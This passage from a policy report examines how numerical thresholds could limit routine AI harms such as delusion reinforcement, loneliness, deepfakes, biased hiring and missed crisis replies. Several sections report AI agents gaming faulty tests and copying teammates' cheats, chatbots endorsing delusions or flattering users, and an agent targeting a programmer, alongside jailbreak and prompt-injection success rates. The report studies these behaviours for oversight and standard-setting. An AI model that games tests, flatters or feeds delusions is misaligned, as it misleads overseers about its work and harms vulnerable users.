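| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Llama had a perfect score on the first reply to the medical request, yet 78% of its replies were unsafe by the 51st. More aggressive requests do not seem to explain the decline, since Llama Guard generally rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on. (A message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful aim.)

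These results describe a user who never gives up, unlike most people. They also rest on two requests and one automated judge. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline, because repetition, length and the model's own earlier lapses all increased together.

Real conversations provide more direct evidence about the effects of length. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave a range of newer models each history up to a chosen message and scored the next reply, then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages of history.

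An extra 100 messages of history increased a model's delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often its earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. They made this adjustment because a long history might simply give a model more bad examples to imitate. The extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm, so a longer history seems to make only some failures more likely.

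The decline may also be avoidable. In its 2025 post, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had picked because they were likely to cause failures. This was the company's own test and covered one kind of danger, but it suggests that developers can improve performance late in a conversation if they measure it.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

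When AI agents work in teams, one failure can cause others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Code that had passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

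When one agent's cheating makes others more likely to cheat, multiplying the rate for lone agents by the number of agents can underestimate the total. For a team of 16, this calculation gives about one agent cheating. But if the tests accept that agent's cheat and the other 15 see it, about 14 of them will probably cheat too.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

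These rates do not describe everyday work, because every problem contained a trap and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Not every model copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

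### Does more use cause more harm?

Loneliness and emotional dependence are harder to count than bad replies or cheating because they may build up over many conversations in which nothing obviously goes wrong. If they grew steadily with use, a limit on messages or hours could control them, much as a limit on ammonia concentration protects people who breathe it every day.

In an early trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers randomised only the topics and whether people typed or talked, not how long they chatted, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks,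 but the trial can't show whether ChatGPT was the reason because it had no comparison group that used no chatbot.

A newer trial did randomise the amount of use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and led participants to see more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the break ended, but the longer break had no clear effect on mood or wider well-being.

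Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. This suggests that an assistant can make people a little lonelier even if it gives no bad answers.

Zhao and colleagues did not find that people who spent more time with AI each day benefited more from stopping, as would be expected if the harm were proportional to use. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the longer-break group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. Despite these weaknesses, the trial is better evidence that use itself affects loneliness than a comparison between heavy and light users.

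Longer studies can follow slower changes, but they give weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The study was not an experiment, so the lack of company may have come before the heavy use.

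How a chatbot behaves may matter as much as how long people use it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to join a group without a chatbot. Although the flattering and neutral groups followed the same schedule, satisfaction with real-life social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

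In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. More than 2,000 people talked to it every weekday for four weeks, and about 1,500 others had a single conversation. Users became most attached to versions that sought a relationship moderately, and the versions that sought one most strongly put some users off. A month of regular use brought no discernible psychological benefit, but users became sadder about ending their conversations.

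Other trials have found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used a well-being app about three and a half days a week reported more positive feelings, and their loneliness fell faster over six weeks than a control group's. The researchers suspect that the app helped because it encouraged real-life actions such as thanking someone. Moore and colleagues cite another randomised trial, in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list.

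Together, these trials give little support for a simple cap on use. A cap of 20 minutes a day would restrict the students' app and the flattering chatbot equally, although the app seems to bring people closer to their friends and the chatbot makes people's friends seem less satisfying.

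## Whether emergency thresholds fit routine harm

Companies and lawmakers have already written emergency thresholds, so the simplest way to limit routine harm would be to reuse them. The argument that they do not fit has four steps:

1. Some serious harm consists of many events that are each too small to reach a trigger.
2. Some serious harm has no clear beginning, so no event occurs that could set off a trigger.
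3. Repetition can change the effect of replies that are each acceptable.
4. Anyone who checks only single events or single replies will therefore miss such harm.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues drew up their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, borrowing from rules in public health, finance and cybersecurity. They then applied the criteria on paper to ten reported incidents. An assessor asks:

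1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules cover this kind of incident? (Existing laws may exclude military uses, for example.)
3. Is it one of a few types that always need escalation, such as help with a biological weapon?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges the whole cluster.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", which is Level 4 on the severity scale?
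6. Do countries have to cooperate to contain it?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Five of the ten incidents escalated:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | A type that always needs escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Severe as a cluster |
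| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe as a cluster |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | A cluster that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A cluster that crossed borders and was hard to reverse |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
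| An AI agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Not severe, but relevant elsewhere |
| Police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Outside the rules' scope |
| A developer allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not help cause the shooting |

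The deepfakes and the psychological harm were escalated only because the fourth question allowed the assessor to add cases together. A single deepfake might score Level 2 or 3. Even the clusters did not reach Level 4 in any one category of harm when the researchers applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining those scores. Gomez and colleagues still count both as escalated, so they must have relied on their own judgement of the total harm.

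The researchers identified four design patterns in laws that lead authorities to miss incidents. Laws often require confirmed harm, even when a developer can see the dangerous act but not its consequences. They apply to incidents one at a time. Some of their definitions are too vague to test, while precise ones leave gaps. For example, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would not meet either numerical threshold in California's SB 53. Finally, they are written for discrete events, even where the harm is continuous.

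The exercise used ten hand-picked incidents, and other assessors might have scored them differently. It shows how such criteria can fail, but not how often.

It also suggests a repair, which is to count incidents together when they share a root cause. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already require firms to do this. If legislators added a similar clause to an AI law, many small events could together reach a threshold that none reaches alone. The first step of the argument therefore identifies a flaw in current AI laws that lawmakers could fix while keeping thresholds for severe events.

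### Millions of sexualised images in days

The deepfakes in the stress test came from the social network X, where Grok altered people's photos on request and posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, 2025, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

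The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated the total at about three million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. It estimated that 23,000 of these showed children by scaling up from 101 such images in a sample of 20,000.

None of these figures shows how many people had consented. Gomez and colleagues cite 6,700 "non-consensual" images an hour and credit the figure to the research group AI Forensics. But according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), it came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images over 24 hours.

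Even so, the harm was plainly large, and it fell outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Thousands of people made separate requests, so no single incident was large enough to count. Grok's developer, xAI, also had a safety framework, dated December 31, the day the surge took off (xAI, 2025). The framework covered malicious use and loss of control but did not prevent the surge.

Defenders of the current approach can reply that a company can correct small harms after release. On January 8, for example, X limited image generation on its network to paying users, and a week later it said it would block requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than 10% by mid-January. Routine harms do differ from emergencies in this respect, because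 nobody could control an engineered pathogen by changing a setting.

But the correction was late and incomplete. Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15. X also acted only after a public outcry, which was possible because Grok posted its images where anyone could see and count them. Conversations with an assistant are normally private, so outsiders cannot spot and report harm in the same way.

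### Rules that already covered the deepfakes

The deepfakes are a good test of whether existing rules deal with routine harm, because so many applied to them. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, yet its own chatbot was posting the images. This counts against another objection, that emergency thresholds need not cover routine harm because usage policies, product liability and ordinary safety tests already deal with it.

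The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and was still deciding in October whether the company had broken the law. An EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That day, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU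 were still accessible, according to a German think tank's count reported in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe should enforce its existing rules before it writes more. The objection is partly right, because a numerical limit that nobody checked would have failed too. However, the Digital Services Act's broad duty let X choose which services and risks to assess. A limit on sexualised images per thousand requests would have required the company to count them.

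A different weakness of product liability is that many people harmed by an AI system do not know that someone has wronged them and have no evidence of it, unlike a woman who finds an altered photo of herself and can use the image as evidence.

### Harm without a starting point

The psychological harm in the stress test was a standing condition, so it had no first incident. Gomez and colleagues also give cumulative manipulation and the gradual decline of reliable information as examples of standing conditions. These conditions are already hurting people, so they are more than hazards that might cause an incident later.

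Counting cases together does not help much here because the total is always large. The invented assistant gives about 1,000 harmful replies a day (an illustrative figure) to users in many countries. If a cluster of harmful replies across borders were enough to trigger an emergency response, the trigger would be met every day, and officials would soon ignore the trigger. If the company exempted the cluster to avoid this, nobody would respond to the harm.

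The objection that an always-met trigger is useless is correct, but it supports the argument that triggers for events do not suit harm that never stops. Gomez and colleagues propose reacting instead when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. That makes the trigger usable again, but it doesn't show whether the normal rate is acceptable. A chatbot that has done serious harm at a steady rate since its release would never activate it.

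### Replies that are acceptable one at a time

The third step of the argument draws on work about much larger dangers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished two routes to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. On the *decisive* route, a single abrupt event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a shock makes it collapse.

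Much earlier writing considered only the decisive route. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his idea of a catastrophe.

To illustrate how harms accumulate, Kasirzadeh imagines the world of 2040 after years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and unemployment. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and institutions that have lost the public's trust can't recover. One objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring in each sector and central oversight of the most advanced systems. This reply gives a reason to try monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitors could tell when a society was close to collapse. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

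The case for limiting routine harm doesn't depend on any of this, because people can suffer serious harm from repeated use of an assistant even if society never comes near collapse.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea of accumulation to ordinary use. Its *Trajectory Neglect Thesis* is that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. For example, someone might repeatedly ask an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But if the assistant keeps confirming the same interpretation and learns which explanations the user likes, the user may find it harder to consider other interpretations.

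Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harm is easy to miss. There is no single bad reply to inspect. The cause is hard to establish, because when someone grows isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have isolated them, they may have turned to it because they were lonely, or both. The harm is also hard to measure, because researchers must decide which change in a person counts as harm and how long to wait for it.

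Li and colleagues draw their main evidence from social media. In one study, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later. Li and colleagues say such findings suggest what to look for in chatbots but don't show that chatbots have the same effects. Their example of the mistrustful user is a possibility to investigate. They do not rank accumulated harms above existential threats.

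The three-week trial of flattering chatbots described earlier is more direct support, because many of the flattering replies would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

But long use may also help people. Li and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness over a week of use, and they point out that good advice is supposed to change what people believe and do. The third step still holds, because it claims only that repetition *can* make acceptable replies harmful. But long use can't be treated as harmful in itself, so a company has to say which outcome it is trying to prevent, such as a worsening delusion, before it can count anything.

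Following users for months before every release would also be expensive. Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product's role, so that a tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a companion or personal adviser.

### A delusion that grows over months

Suppose a man asks an assistant in January whether his neighbours are sending him signals with their lights. The assistant says it can see why he wonders. He returns every night, and by May the assistant is helping him keep a log of the signals. In July he stops sleeping and goes to hospital. (This case is invented.)

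None of the assistant's replies in January would fail an ordinary safety test, and the harm has no obvious start date. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk clearly does not cover harm to one patient. His illness could count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, but only if someone linked it to the assistant.

That is unlikely, because the company has the conversations but does not know that he is in hospital, while his doctors know he is ill but may never see the conversations. Gomez and colleagues describe this as a general problem with AI incidents, in which developers can see the warning signs but have the least incentive to report them, and those who could judge the harm can't see what led to it.

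Even with all the records, a psychiatrist might not be able to tell whether the man would have fallen ill without the assistant. He may have been talking to it every night because he was already becoming ill. The objection that causation in a single case is often unknowable is therefore strong.

However, it weakens a trigger that depends on single cases more than it weakens a limit on a rate. EPA didn't need to identify which workers ammonia would harm, because it compared groups of workers with different exposures. Researchers can do the same with chatbots, for example by randomly assigning people to different versions. The replayed conversations described earlier are a start, but they show only how models respond, not how many more people become ill.

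### A hiring tool with a small bias

Suppose that a million men and a million equally qualified women apply for jobs in a year through the same AI tool. It shortlists 10% of the men and 9% of the women, so 10,000 women miss a shortlist they would have made at the men's rate. (All these figures are illustrative.)

No woman can show that she is one of the 10,000, so product liability would be of little use to her. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex would see ten men and nine women on the shortlist, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company that sells the tool could compare all two million applications and would find a gap far too large to be due to chance.

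Emergency thresholds are almost no use for routine harms. The closest fit is the EU AI Act's rule on breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. But as Gomez and colleagues point out, to apply it, someone would first have to list those obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each and work out how a breach would appear in a developer's data.

Ordinary tests come closer to fitting routine harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule of thumb that the selection rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most advantaged group. This rule applies to the pattern across many decisions, which is the right approach to this kind of harm. But the invented tool passes easily with 90%. A tool with 81% would also pass, even though women would lose 19,000 places, because the rule limits the ratio between the groups and not the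 number of people who lose out.

Most tests lack even a rule like this. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 research papers. Only about 27% had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where the threshold should be. No paper explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring. The review mostly covers work published before late 2023, so newer measures may be better. Still, the review weakens the claim that ordinary tests already address routine harm, because without a criterion, a company cannot use a test result to decide when to stop.

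### What an emergency threshold can show

None of these cases is a reason to drop emergency thresholds for engineered pathogens or major cyberattacks. Those thresholds have problems too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate. But companies could define catastrophic risk better and still not know how often an assistant encourages a delusion.

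The argument does show that crossing no emergency threshold is not enough to show that a system is safe for daily use. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would give the same result whether the model gave ten harmful replies a day or 10,000, so the result is no evidence of how many it gives. Li and colleagues similarly argue that tests of single replies cannot show that months of use are safe. Reports of serious incidents are somewhat more informative, since they should become more frequent as harm increases, but they include only the cases that someone noticed and traced to the system.

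## Numerical thresholds now used for routine harm

A few organisations have set numerical thresholds for routine harm. US regulators have a threshold for unequal hiring, an industry consortium grades chatbots on how often they give dangerous replies, and a nonprofit that advises parents expects chatbots to recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures from teenagers. None of these numbers is based on an estimate of how much harm people would suffer at that level.

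### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The invented hiring tool that shortlisted 10% of men and 9% of women passed an 80% rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. A panel convened by California's fair-employment agency in 1971 reportedly chose 80% as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted the figure in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that the procedure put the lower-rate group at a disadvantage. They described the rule as a practical way to direct their attention to serious gaps, and did not intend it as a legal definition of discrimination.

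Suppose an employer shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 150 women (24%). (All the hiring figures here are illustrative.) The ratio is:

24% ÷ 30% = 0.80

The employer just passes. With one woman fewer on the shortlist, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would fail.

In small samples, chance can easily decide whether a tool passes. Suppose an employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants uses a tool that gives each of them a 10% chance of selection. Women's selection rate would fall below 0.8 times men's about 29% of the time, and men's would fall below 0.8 times women's equally often. The tool would therefore fail more than half the time despite being unbiased.

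In very large samples chance hardly matters, but the rule still ignores any gap smaller than a fifth, which is why the invented tool passed. A test of statistical significance would catch the tool's gap, but with a million applicants of each sex it would also flag a difference between 10% and 9.9%. Whether the 1,000 places lost in that case are too many depends on how much harm is acceptable, which a significance test can't determine. Under the 1978 guidelines, a gap smaller than a fifth can still count against an employer if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on only a few applicants.

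The result also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. If a screening tool selects 99% of men and 96% of women, the selection rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 97%, but the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate mostly compares one chatbot with others, whereas the four-fifths rule compares two groups of people. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The prompts are designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies, and MLCommons keeps 12,000 of them private for the official test. A group of AI models then labels each reply as violating the rules or not.

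A chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that violate the rules. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference model to get a ratio, and four of the five grades depend on that ratio:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate the rules |
| Very Good | At most half the reference model's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
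| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The "reference model" is a composite. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fairly open weights, so that others can run them, and fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It uses the worse of their two scores as the reference, which guarantees that at least two small, widely available models earn "Good" or better. This also makes the standard realistic, since a company that does much worse could have used one of those models instead.

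The drawback is that a chatbot's grade can change even when the chatbot hasn't. Suppose the invented assistant violates the rules in 1% of its replies to the test. If the reference rate is also 1%, the assistant is graded "Good". If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 0.3%, the ratio rises to 3.3 and the assistant becomes "Poor", although its replies are the same. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and see this as a way to raise standards over time. But if every small model violated the rules often, a chatbot that did the same could still be graded "Good".

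MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve were graded "Good" or "Very Good". MLCommons warns that a good grade indicates low risk compared with the reference, not an absence of risk.

Only the top grade has a fixed limit. Ghosh and colleagues call 0.1% the "current ideal" and set it beyond what chatbots could then achieve, to encourage progress. On 12,000 prompts, it allows 12 violating replies. This is a very strict test of the automated labels as well as the chatbot, because MLCommons tuned its labelling models to miss as few bad replies as possible, so they flag many good ones. If they wrongly flagged more than one good reply in 1,000, even a perfect chatbot would probably miss the top grade. This error affects the relative grades less because it also inflates the reference score. MLCommons'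 *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned "Excellent" in version 1.0 or in a later test of resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards.

### Why 0.1% of test prompts is not 0.1% of messages

If 0.1% of all the invented assistant's replies violated the rules, there would be 200,000 violations a day. But most people ask about harmless things, such as recipes or spreadsheets. If only one message in 1,000 resembled a test prompt, the same test score would imply about 200 violations a day. Both figures are illustrative. Converting the score into a harm rate therefore requires knowing how often people send messages like the test prompts.

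Even then the score could be too low, because a real user can rephrase a request until it works. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve its prompts, and the success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

AILuminate also leaves out much of the routine harm discussed so far. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and MLCommons excludes hazards that it says need a longer context or repeated interaction, such as bias. The test would also miss the case of the man whose assistant slowly encouraged his delusion.

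The rules for single replies have gaps too. The self-harm category covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm, so a reply that merely overlooks a hint of suicidal intent could pass. Medical advice violates the rules if it has no disclaimer, so a wrong dose followed by "ask your doctor" might also pass. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark does not cover.

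Later releases have widened the benchmark without closing these gaps. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The jailbreak test is a draft that still uses single prompts, and MLCommons describes its error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme, with backers including KPMG, Google and Microsoft, to help companies check whether AI systems are reliable. The definition of "Good" as "about as safe as a good small model" will matter more if buyers come to rely on the grades.

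### A 95% pass mark for crisis replies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, 2026. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after.

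The most relevant part for a limit on routine harm used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and checked each reply:

| Share of the 201 replies that did this | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
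| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute applies its 95% pass mark separately to five kinds of severe harm, and ChatGPT fell below it on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania. After the launch, 88% of relevant replies about suicide and self-harm offered some resource, the same as before. For eating disorders, the share rose from 78% to 83%.

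These results are better evidence that ChatGPT fell short of the threshold than that the teen mode made it worse. The overall fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be chance. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The drop in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, especially for depression, where the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%.

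But a reply can be good without a crisis resource. The institute's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a teenager with an eating disorder a minimum calorie target, and told her to speak to her mother and see a paediatrician. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one. A chatbot could score 100% on detection by adding a hotline number to every message, but teenagers might then stop reading it. A pass mark for detection therefore also needs a limit on false alarms.

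### Where the 95% comes from

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says the institute puts catching as many crises as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms, because a missed crisis can be fatal. The institute doesn't demand perfection, since humans make mistakes too. It says that clinical guidance and expert input inform its thresholds, and that it may revise them as the evidence develops. This reasoning explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is 95% rather than 90% or 99%.

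The institute's executive director seems to want more. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* quotes him as saying that ChatGPT should refer users to help "in 100% of the cases". The difference is large for a popular service. If 100,000 messages a day to the invented assistant called for a crisis resource (also an illustrative figure), a 95% success rate would leave 5,000 a day without one. The institute considers a product's reach in its overall ratings, and notes that a failure rate tolerable in a niche product can harm many children in a popular one. But the pass mark is a share of prompts, so it doesn't take reach into account.

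According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work and that much of it may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. This objection matters for another part of the assessment, in which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts for up to an hour, and no linked parent received an alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer. The delay also doesn't explain why ChatGPT's replies left out crisis resources, since the chatbot can include those without a link to a parent.

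OpenAI's own numerical target is to notify parents within an hour of the prompt. This limits how long a parent waits once the system has flagged a message, but not how many crises the system may fail to flag.

The institute's funding is a reason to look closely at its methods, though not an obvious reason to suspect bias against OpenAI. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the institute's annual budget at $20 million. Part of the money comes from industry, including makers of products that the institute rates, and Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation is a funder. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. A more direct weakness is that it did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed with each other.

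### Cheating rates without a pass mark

The security startup Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results from 17 tests of how AI models behave. One test measures how often agents cheat on a task across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

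Gray Swan sets no pass mark, but in a passage quoted by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it says the cheating rate to aim for is "very close to 0%". Its reason is that agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent with ten such chances a day (an illustrative figure) would cheat about once every 12 days at a rate of 0.8%, and about once every two and a half days at 4.1%. This reasoning is sound, but "very close to 0%" leaves a buyer to decide whether 0.8% is close enough.

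Choosing a pass mark would be difficult because the rate of cheating depends so much on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. With a limit of 5%, the same model would pass Gray Swan's test and fail CheatBench. Both results could be right because the tests use different scenarios. A limit on cheating would have to specify the test or, better, refer to cheating in real work.

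Missed cases can also make a measured rate too low. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. AILuminate's labelling models err towards overcounting, so a 1% rate from one source could not be compared directly with a 1% rate from the other.

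Someone comparing safety scores might also easily mistake a success rate over several attempts for a rate per attempt. Gray Swan tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.16% per attempt.

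### Scores in system cards

Developers publish many more rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI has typically reported how often a model's replies to difficult prompts comply with the company's rules, broken down by subject. Anthropic has reported how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The refusal rate helps to reveal the kind of overreaction that ChatGPT showed with ADHD.

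Developers usually compare these scores with those of earlier models and do not name a minimum for release. For example, OpenAI reported a score of 91% for difficult conversations about suicide, up from 77% for the previous version of the model, but these scores don't show whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that scored 85%. Developers also choose the prompts and can make them harder as their models improve, so a score can fall even when the model has become safer.

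Such rates can still show that a model is far worse than its rivals, and Gray Swan's chief scientist hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". But as Common Sense Media points out, families and schools cannot judge from a leaderboard score alone whether a product is safe enough for them.

### The basis of each number

| Number | Basis | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate at least four-fifths of the highest group's | Expert compromise that regulators adopted | The gap between groups is no more than a fifth |
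| "Good" on AILuminate | What the best small open models achieve | The chatbot does about as well as those models on the test |
| "Excellent" on AILuminate | A goal that no tested model had reached | At most one labelled violation per 1,000 test prompts |
| 95% of clear crisis disclosures | Expert judgement, because a miss can be fatal | Nearly all the test prompts that needed a resource received one |

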